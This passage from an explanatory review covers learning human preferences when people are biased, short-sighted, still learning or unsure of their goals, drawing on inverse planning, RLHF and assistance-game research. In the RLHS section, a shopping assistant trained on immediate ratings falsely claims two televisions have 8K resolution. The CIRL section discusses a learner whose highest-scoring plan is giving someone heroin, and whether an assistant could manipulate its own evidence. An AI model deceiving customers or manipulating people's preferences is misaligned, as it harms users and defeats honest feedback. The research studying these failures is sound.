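- They told 120 people that the character knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.
- Another 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences came up more often than temptation. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each path.
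- Fifty people saw a character choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The model gave a probability of 59 percent that the character preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants thought so. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The 54 percent in the last result has a margin of error of seven points, so it is consistent with an even split. The result still shows that many people don't simply count choices. As in the maze studies, the learner's agreement with observers doesn't prove that it would be right about real people. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

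The same approach extends to what people notice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), the learner infers from a driver's actions which objects the driver tends to attend to. This method might have helped with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. So far the researchers have tested it on artificial drivers in traffic scenes from real roads.

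### Biases as edits to one equation

Chan and colleagues wanted to compare many biases on equal terms, so they expressed each one as a change to the Bellman update. This is the standard calculation for planning over many steps:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s. For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value γV(s′) for every state s′ that might follow, then averages these sums, weighted by the probabilities P. The highest average becomes the new value of s. Repeating this for all states carries information about distant rewards back to earlier states, one step per round, until the values stop changing. A perfectly rational person acts on these final values. Changing any part of the formula models a person who makes a particular kind of error.

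| Bias | What changes in the update | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum | The person sometimes picks worse actions |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n and rescaled | At n = 2, an 80 percent chance feels like 94 percent |
| Optimism | Better outcomes get extra probability, by a factor exp(ω × value) | At ω = 1, even odds become 88 percent for an outcome worth two points more |
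| Loss aversion | A logarithm shrinks large rewards, and a factor c multiplies losses | Losses can outweigh gains of the same size |
| Extremal bias | A maximum replaces the sum of present and future reward | One intense moment counts for more than a long pleasant stretch |
| Myopia | γ is smaller, or the update stops after h rounds | Distant rewards count for little or nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The total is divided by a number that grows with future value | The near future loses value fastest |

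The experiments used simulated people because researchers can check a learner's answer only if they know what the person really wants. With real people, they could find that out only by assuming something about their biases, a problem that affects all of preference learning.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. Simulated people with each bias took 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner knew the exact bias and computed a full posterior over the reward functions. The researchers scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

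Given enough behaviour to learn from, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which a person revealed more than a rational person did. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps, a strong optimist was the most informative, followed by someone with n = 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula. That setting describes the reverse of the illusion, since it makes all outcomes seem almost equally likely. Many other settings made learning harder, especially extreme ones. Because the researchers compared the best setting of each bias with rational behaviour, the result shows that biases can help a learner, but not that typical biases do.

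Rational behaviour is often the same under many reward functions. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 points and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first, so the learner can never tell which value is right. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time, depending on the value, so a long enough record of choices would separate the three cases. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a learner can eventually infer everything about the rewards from Boltzmann choices but nothing from rational ones. The proof depends on the learner knowing β, since choices alone determine only the product of β and the rewards.

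### Short-sighted drivers

The driving task shows the same effect in a more realistic setting. A simulated driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while holding a target speed. The learner must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knows how many.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true weight |
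|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The learner started by giving each of four possible weights on speed a probability of 25 percent. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever their weight on speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed. If they cared a lot, they tried to pass the car in front and went off the road, and this mistake showed the learner that they put a high weight on speed.

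A second method, which returned a single reward function instead of a posterior, gave similar results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the recovered and true weights was 0.999 for drivers with three steps of foresight and 0.35 for those with seven. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers started its search at the true weights.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could act short-sightedly on purpose when teaching a robot. They have not tested this with real people, who might be no better at imitating a particular planning horizon than at planning well.

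### Assuming noise when there is bias

All these gains require the learner to know the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it assume a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 instead, its errors were far larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

The discounting example shows how observing a choice can make a learner with the wrong model worse off. Suppose half the people it observes have goal L, half have goal S, and all discount hyperbolically. The prior gives the true goal a probability of 50 percent. After one choice, a learner with the correct model gives it 51 percent on average (a geometric mean, which corresponds to log loss), while a learner with the patient-chooser model gives it 25 percent. The patient-chooser model does well with people who have goal S, but nearly everyone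 with goal L also takes the small reward, so the learner becomes confident that they don't want the large one.

In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted person crosses a small grid to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann learner infers that the far reward can't be much better than the near one. But the path contains no information about the far reward, because the person never considered it.

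Most designers can't model someone's biases perfectly, but a rough model may be enough. Chan and colleagues tested learners that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, and in many cases these still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. They also tested learners that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. In one case the person looked only a fixed number of steps ahead while the learner assumed steep discounting, and in the other the roles were reversed. Both learners beat the Boltzmann model. These results, which come mainly from small random problems, suggest that a designer who knows that a user is impatient, but not how impatient, may still benefit from modelling the bias. The designer still has to guess the type of bias, and learning it from the same behaviour as the reward has its own difficulties.

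### Whether a lower β is good enough

A β of 10 describes someone who hardly ever makes a serious mistake. A lower β would make the learner less confident, and perhaps less wrong, without any model of the bias. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave a simulated person a known reward function, observed the person's choices, and found the β that best fitted those choices. The learner then used this β to infer unknown rewards in small grid worlds. They compared this learner with one that used a default β of 1 and one that had a perfect model of the bias.

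For myopia and extremal bias, the learner with the fitted β made better decisions than the one with the default β. For optimism, fitting β made no difference, and both learners did worse as the optimism or pessimism grew stronger. Even where fitting helped, the learner with the fitted β often did much worse than one with a perfect model of the bias.

One reason is that the best β can depend on what the person wanted during calibration. In the discounting example, suppose the designer keeps the patient-chooser model and asks the impatient person to act as if the later reward were worth 3. The person takes the small reward 98 percent of the time, which fits a β of 2. If the later reward is instead worth 8, the person still takes the small reward 91 percent of the time. No positive β makes the worse option the more likely choice, so the best fit is 0. With β = 0, the learner's probability for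 L stays at 0.50 whatever the person chooses, which is close to the correct 0.48. With β = 2, it falls to 0.003 after one choice, which is even less accurate than the 0.05 given by the default β.

In the grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β varied little between reward functions for myopic people and more for optimistic people. Under the Boltzmann model, no reward function could reproduce the behaviour of extreme optimists. The model fitted extremely myopic people well, but about equally well under every reward function the researchers sampled, so the learner could not infer which was right.

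They also prove that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. If someone picks an option worth two points less than the best, its probability under the true reward function is at most exp(−2β). This bound is 14 percent at β = 1 and 0.2 percent at β = 3, so one mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, however low. A designer who is unsure of β should therefore guess low.

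The value of β also affects which type of feedback a robot should request. Jeon and colleagues' simulated robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this holds only for fairly reliable people. At low β, comparisons are more informative even if the person is equally reliable at both, because a demonstration offers many more ways to do something uninformative. In a study with seven people, a slippery control made demonstrations difficult while comparisons remained easy. Fitting a separate β to each type of feedback improved learning from demonstrations without worsening learning from comparisons, and it helped most when the robot could choose which type to request. Seven people are too few to say much about how large the benefit would be elsewhere, and fitting β this way requires people to pursue an assigned goal, which is harder to arrange in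 everyday tasks such as cooking than in a game.

Other extensions keep the Boltzmann formula but model errors as more systematic. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply it to whole policies instead of separate actions. A person who makes an error is then likely to repeat it, and the learner can infer the habit from observation. This method predicted human behaviour about as well as models trained on far more human data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each person both a β and an error in the reward they pursue, since β alone assumes that people know the true reward. With only one person to learn from, the learner needs a further assumption to separate the error from the true reward, because adding three points to one and subtracting three from the other would leave the behaviour unchanged.

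### How far ahead real people look

Chan and colleagues simulated all their people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Earlier research suggested that people look less far ahead under time pressure and stop considering a plan once it involves a large loss. The researchers therefore let the planning depth change from moment to moment. Their model trains several policies on one shared reward function, each adding up the reward over a different number of steps. A separate network then decides how much weight each policy gets in each situation:

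π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) πₕ(a|s)

Here πₕ is the policy that looks h steps ahead, and p(h|s) is its weight in situation s. Each policy uses a learned estimate of what will follow beyond those h steps.

The table shows the share of moments in held-out episodes when the model's most probable action matched the person's.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
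| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour without inferring a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight improved the predictions, and letting it vary improved them further. Whether foresight shortened or lengthened depended on the task. Near a vehicle, pedestrians' behaviour fitted the shorter-sighted policies better, whereas drivers' behaviour fitted the longer-sighted ones. A model with one fixed horizon for everyone would not capture this difference.

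For preference learning, though, the rewards matter more than the predictions, and assuming a more realistic planner changed the rewards rather little in these tasks. The rewards inferred with limited foresight had a correlation of about 0.75 with those from standard IRL for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of a single method agreed with each other only slightly better. Copying behaviour gave the most accurate predictions without inferring any preferences, so predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether a learner has correctly inferred what someone wants.

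Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaire answers. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (p = 0.033), but the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. They describe the depth as a proxy for foresight, an interpretation that experimenters could test by putting people under time pressure.

### A separate β for every comparison

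Biases also affect the comparisons that developers use to train language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) begins with the Linda problem, an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such answers learns to score the mistaken answer higher.

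Horter and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula but set β separately for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the person's chosen answer reflects a bias, and

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the threshold at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The judge rates the choice and not just the question, so the choice of someone who avoids the Linda mistake still counts almost fully. When the judge rated only the question, the benefit disappeared.

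They tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with an unbiased answer and a biased one. They simulated the labels rather than collecting them from people, and made the biased answer win three out of four comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Unbiased answers on test questions |
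|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed or random β | about 2% |
| β set for each comparison | 67.6% |

No fixed β can help here, because it scales the influence of all four labels equally, so the three biased ones still outweigh the unbiased one. With separate values of, say, 0.05 for biased labels and 0.95 for unbiased ones, the three biased labels start with a combined weight of 0.15, against 0.95 for the unbiased one. The method also worked with equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels (82.7 percent) and with five biased labels to one unbiased (53.5 percent). On a second set of only 205 questions, it did far better than a fixed β, but its advantage over the untuned model was not statistically significant.

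This β depends on which answer the person chose, so the formula no longer gives a true likelihood. If the unbiased answer is worth two points more, the values above give a probability of 0.87 for choosing it and 0.48 for choosing the biased one, which add up to 1.35 instead of 1. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence. A model of the bias itself would predict how often it affects someone with a given goal, as the hyperbolic model does for impatience.

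The usefulness of the weights depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85 percent of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge consistently got backwards, and reversed its scores for those. In the main experiment, every question had the same mix of one unbiased label and three biased ones, so all the information about which labels to trust came from the judge. The result shows that a good judge can overcome bad labels, but not how well the method would work with real annotators, whose mistakes are less regular and harder to spot.

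### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit answers risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. They add that mental shortcuts save people time, but that a language model doesn't need them and may pass them on to users who accept its answers without much question.

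This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where one answer is logically wrong, but a weaker one for matters of taste. Someone who takes a reward of 5 now may have goal L and be giving in to temptation, or have goal S and be choosing well. A judge that labels the choice "present bias" assumes goal L. Under the hyperbolic model, the choice itself leaves the two goals almost equally likely, so the judge's confidence would have to be based on something else, such as what most people want or what the judge thinks they should want.

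Taking choices at face value also assumes that people choose reflectively. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models the users of an online platform as having an impulsive side and a reflective one. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If only the reflective side made decisions, a long session would be reasonable evidence that the user was enjoying it. When the impulsive side also makes decisions, a platform that treats time spent as a measure of preference may mostly learn which content users find hard to stop viewing.

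Another option is to collect less biased feedback, so that the learner has less to correct. *RLHS* does this by showing people simulated consequences before they rate a chatbot's responses. Ordinary ratings depend on what people expect to happen, and the chatbot can influence those expectations. In one example, a shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The simulated outcome depends on the products' real features, so a false claim can't improve it.

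The researchers trained one shopping assistant on each kind of rating, using a language model as the evaluator, and recruited 200 people to try them. Immediately after the conversation, people gave the assistant trained on immediate ratings an average of 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. Once buyers had found out whether their purchase met their requirements, the first assistant's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64 percent for the first and 23 percent for the second. Participants were assigned requirements that a product either met or didn't, which made the outcome easier to simulate than most. The researchers expect decisions with long chains of consequences to need a more elaborate method.

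## People who do not know their own goals

The smoker who gives in to temptation and the driver who looks only three steps ahead know what they want but act on it imperfectly. Other people don't know what they want. They may still be finding out what they like, be wrong about why they chose something, or have no settled preference until someone asks. A designer should not treat all these cases as random error, because someone who is exploring will choose more consistently over time, while someone who answers without having a view probably won't.

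### Choices made while still finding out

A film viewer who hasn't yet discovered that they like thrillers faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly picks one of several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates, and has to balance trying new arms against returning to the best one so far. Regret is how much less the player wins than they would by always picking the arm with the highest rate.

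Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, added a robot to this game. (Lawrence Chan also led the 2021 study of biases.) In each round the person asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person receives the reward. The robot sees the request but never the reward. Its likelihood for a series of requests is

P(u₁, …, u_T | g) = Σ Π P(u_t | the person's experience before round t) × P(r_t | a_t, g)

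Here g is the set of true payout rates, a_t is the arm the robot pulls in round t, and r_t is the reward. The product is over the rounds, and the sum is over all the rewards the person might have received. The goal affects a request only through earlier rewards, so the first request carries no information about g.

Suppose a viewer watches three thrillers and then two comedies, using a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a genre after a good film and switching after a bad one. Then the first two thrillers were good, the third was bad, and the first comedy was good. If all rates of enjoyment were equally likely beforehand, the viewer can expect to enjoy 60 percent of thrillers and 67 percent of comedies. A learner that counts choices would instead put thrillers ahead.

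A person who is worse at learning can be easier for a robot to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, because one bad film makes the viewer abandon a favourite genre. But when each reward is simply good or bad, each request reveals whether the previous reward was good. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can then do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

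A person who already knows the payout rates is even easier to help. If they ask for the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm they have requested most. With two arms and a person who asks for the better one 70 percent of the time, the paper's upper bound on the expected number of wrong pulls is about 12, however long the game lasts.

The same rule can fail with someone who is learning. Suppose a café's coffee is always worth 0.5, while its tea is worth 1 on four visits in five and 0 on the rest. A customer whose first cup of tea is worth 0 goes back to coffee. Once the robot also settles on coffee, the customer never gets the evidence that would change their mind, and loses 0.3 per visit on average from then on. The robot could prevent this by occasionally bringing tea. If the customer usually asks for whatever has been best so far, the robot can do this less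 and less often and the average regret will still shrink to zero.

The researchers tested this with simulated people in 50-round games with four arms, each giving a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much the robot's help raised or lowered the total reward.

| How the simulated person learned | Robot knew the strategy | Robot assumed the person knew the payout rates |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with 10% random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
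| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it is likely to be the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours promising or little-tried arms, with noise) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that assumed people knew their own goals did worse than no robot. The exception is the strategy that the paper includes as a model of human behaviour, so the harm to real people might be smaller than the other four cases suggest, though no real people took part. The first strategy was the safest assumption for a designer who has to guess which one a person uses, since a robot trained on it helped all four of the weaker kinds of learner.

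In a variant where the robot could act before the person did, the robot learned to pull the arms evenly at first so that the person could find out what each was like, then let the person choose, and finally stick with the arm the person seemed to favour. A robot trained to assume that the person already knew their own preferences skipped the first step.

### What an observer can learn from a learner

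Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a predictor that only observes a person. They prove results for two models of the person, which differ in their assumptions about the less attractive options.

A no-regret learner is a person whose total regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, for instance, the person's total regret after 10,000 choices is at most 100, an average of 0.01 per choice. The definition doesn't specify how the person explores.

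To predict such a person's best action, it is enough to guess after each choice that the last action is worth 1 and everything else 0. Acting on this guess means copying the person one step late. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by acting on the guesses is

D ≤ 1 + Σ [R(best action) − R(a_t)] ≤ 1 + f(T)

The 1 covers the first round, when the predictor has nothing to copy. The sum is the person's own regret over their choices up to T − 1. When the situation varies, the predictor copies the person's last action in each state, and the 1 becomes the number of states.

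This guarantee requires no likelihood, but the predictor learns very little about what the person wants by copying them. Suppose a viewer watches only thrillers from the first evening. The viewer has no regret whether only thrillers are worth watching or every genre is equally good. The record is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be far from at least one of the two reward functions, and its total error grows in proportion to T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee more than the best action. If the thrillers run out, the predictor has no basis for its next suggestion.

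The other model is a person who follows the Boltzmann rule using current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the true ones. With β fixed, such a person never quite stops picking the worse options, and so reveals how much worse they are. The predictor takes the share p(a) of past choices that went to each action and sets

R(a) = (1/β) [log p(a) − the average of log p over all actions]

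If a viewer's choices are 60 percent thrillers, 30 percent comedies and 10 percent documentaries, and β is 1, the estimated rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Early exploration distorts the shares, but this effect fades. If the errors in the person's own estimates add up to about √T, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The method requires a known β, the guarantee applies only once the person has tried every option, and the bound is weak for options the person rarely picks.

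Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can also predict this person's choice probabilities with a total error of at most about β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions. They make a similar conjecture for changing situations. A proof would also give a guarantee about the best action, which they don't yet have for Boltzmann learners. They leave open whether the results hold when rewards are partly random, as when a film in a favourite genre turns out to be dull. Their Boltzmann learner also eventually knows every reward exactly, and they acknowledge that people do not.

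### Wrong explanations of one's own choices

People can be wrong about why they chose something, so asking them may not be a reliable alternative to waiting for them to learn. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by at a stall which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. A study of four different nightgowns with 378 people also found a bias towards the right-hand end.

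A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that ignored position would infer that the right-hand pair has 1.4 more points of reward than the left-hand pair. If the shopper explained the choice by saying "the knit is finer", that would give the learner false evidence about what the shopper values. Shuffling the order removes the position effect on average, but the explanation would still be false.

People also credited influences that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a passage from a novel, and some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no difference to how moving readers found the passage, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

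Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and concede that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, which is different from introspecting on the decision itself. The distinction matters for the philosophy of introspection but doesn't help a preference learner much, because the learner needs to know which causes would operate again in a different shop.

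*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a better-controlled test. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26 percent counting the swaps they reported afterwards. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

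Raters judged the explanations of swapped choices to be as confident and detailed as those of real ones. About 13 percent of the explanations of swapped choices cited something unique to the wrong face, such as earrings. But about 11 percent cited something true only of the original face, such as a smile, so some explanations did contain information about the real choice.

Detection rates vary widely between studies. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents noticed about 10 percent of swaps immediately but more than half in retrospect. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* used rating scales, and its participants detected 40.5 percent of 264 changes.

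Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that people fail to notice the swaps at all in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They tested 64 people on computers and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people mentioned them, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed and kept quiet. This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated the blindness, but weaker evidence that people notice nearly every swap, because only 11 participants in the first experiment had usable pupil data for swaps they never reported.

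Wu (2026) repeated the test in *Aligning to Illusions* with the kind of comparison developers use in RLHF. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice, but sometimes the answers had been swapped, so they were asked to explain why they preferred the one they had rejected. They objected to 9 percent of 200 swaps. Wu argues that this casts doubt on the labels themselves. However, the swaps came after people had chosen, so the result mainly shows that people are poor at catching a mistaken record of their choice.

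This matters for any assistant that checks its conclusions by telling the user, "You preferred the first one," and seeing whether the user objects. If users object to 9 percent of wrong statements and never to right ones, the likelihood ratio for no objection is 1 to 0.91, or about 1.1. That is almost no evidence that the assistant is right, whether users miss the mistakes or are too polite to mention them.

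### Preferences that form when someone asks

A mistaken record can also change what people prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments may come to like the option they originally rejected. Preferences can also depend on how someone elicits them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but assign B a higher numerical value.

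The classic examples involve bets. Suppose one bet offers a 90 percent chance of $5 and another a 30 percent chance of $16. Many people would choose the safer bet but ask more to sell the riskier one. A learner that treats both answers as noisy measurements of one reward function will average them, so its estimate depends on how many questions of each kind the person answers. Slovic later concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

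*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these constructed preferences, which still reveal what the person weighed up, from non-attitudes. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no view at all, so they contain no information about what those people value.

The researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, the same annotator's ratings of nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The researchers classify the greeting ratings as a non-attitude. They classify the celebrity ratings as a constructed preference,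 because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

Of 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly repeated material, the researchers classified 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of which content could support a real preference. Some of the variation may be due to carelessness, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that the variation persists among annotators who pass attention checks.

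The other dataset contained ratings of how harmful requests were. The less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data as well as adding noise. But part of the difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting the less consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

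### What goes wrong when a learner assumes self-knowledge

Some designs assume that people know their own goals. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a person and an AI system share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The AI system learns it from what the person does, and both try to maximize it. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues that the prior matters much less than the rule for updating it, and that "the human knows the true reward and is noisily rational" is a false rule.

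Armstrong's main example is heroin. Most people would refuse it if asked beforehand, but would probably ask for more after being given some. Suppose a learner considers three reward functions, in which the person never wants heroin, always wants it, or wants it only after having had some. If the wrong answer always has a reward three points lower than the right one and β is 1, a refusal followed by a request has a probability of 0.05 under either of the first two and 0.91 under the third. Even if the third has a prior of 1 percent, three such pairs of answers raise its probability to 99 percent.

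These answers show which option the person prefers in each situation, but not which situation is better. If the learner's reward function gives more points for a satisfied craving than for a refused offer, its highest-scoring plan is to give the person heroin first. In a follow-up essay, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong adds that the learner only needs to predict people's answers, not run the experiment. The learner would need increasingly complicated reward functions to explain human behaviour, and the highest-scoring plans for some of these would be disastrous.

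Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI system playing such a game optimally would not deliberately manipulate what it learns. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible posteriors equals the prior. If an assistant is 50 percent confident in a goal and a "yes" would raise that to 80 percent, an equally likely "no" must lower it to 20. So the assistant can't plan to become more confident in a convenient goal. It might still give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, and then draw the wrong conclusion. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, added that a person in a cooperative game can warn the system in advance. Armstrong agreed that this makes CIRL slightly safer, but said the warning matters little to a system that can already predict everything the person would say.

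Armstrong and Shah disagreed less than it first appeared. Armstrong later acknowledged misunderstanding Shah's point, which was only about deliberate manipulation. Shah agreed that updating over all reward functions while assuming that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". Armstrong proposes a joint prior over what people want and how they behave, but says that choosing that prior is most of the problem.

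The assistive bandit assumes that people learn what they like instead of already knowing it, but this doesn't solve the heroin problem. Armstrong compares heroin with strawberries, which a person might dislike at first and come to love after a few tries. In both cases the person tries something and then asks for more, so an assistant using a win-stay, lose-shift likelihood would conclude that they had found out what they like. Shah conceded that assistance games don't come close to addressing the difference between the two cases.

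### The case for keeping one reward function

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. A preference records that one option ranks above another but not why, so a learner can't tell how the person would judge something new. They propose modelling decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by separate standards such as beauty or honesty, weigh these against one another as far as they can, and then decide.

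People may be unable to weigh some options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If forced to choose, they might pick each half the time, and a Boltzmann learner would then give the two options equal rewards. But if the options were equally good, a small moving grant should make the person prefer to move, and for many people it wouldn't.

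Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of change over time. When people discover what they enjoy, a preference learner can still aim for what they would want if they were better informed. When people's values drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, their later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They therefore want general-purpose assistants to follow standards for what a good assistant does, instead of trying to satisfy a single reward function.

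There is still a good case for the standard model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of clearly better and worse chatbot answers reflect stable preferences. Variation alone doesn't refute the model either. If someone picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, random utility treats this as a weak preference for A, which is often a fair description. Extra parameters for the annotator and the question can account for more of the inconsistency.

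A reward function can also depend on circumstances. Armstrong points out that people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and a single function can easily represent this. But a function with enough conditions can fit any behaviour, including the answers about heroin. On this evidence, assuming a fixed reward function is reasonable for a short task in a familiar setting, but much riskier when an assistant works with someone for years or can influence what that person wants.

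### Likelihoods for goals that change

If the goal can change, the learner needs a second model alongside P(u|g), for how one goal gives way to another:

P(g_t | past) = Σ P(g_t | g_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) P(g_{t−1} | past)

The sum runs over the possible previous goals, and a_{t−1} is what the assistant did. Suppose a person has one of two goals and a 10 percent chance of switching each month. An assistant that is 95 percent sure of the current goal should be 86 percent sure a month later and 62 percent sure after six months, unless it gets new evidence.

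If the question influences the answer, the likelihood must include the question, q. For a choice between A and B, the designer could add a term to the Bradley–Terry log-odds:

log-odds of A = β[r(A) − r(B)] + b(q)

Suppose people pick A 80 percent of the time with one wording and 40 percent with another. The log-odds of picking A are 1.39 and −0.41. If the two wordings shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the underlying preference is at the midpoint, 0.49, which corresponds to choosing A 62 percent of the time. But the learner can safely conclude only how people answer each version, not whether the shifts are equal or whether any preference exists apart from the wordings.

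Answers from people with no view call for a mixture:

P(u|g, q) = (1 − λ) P_Boltzmann(u|g) + λ P_no view(u|q)

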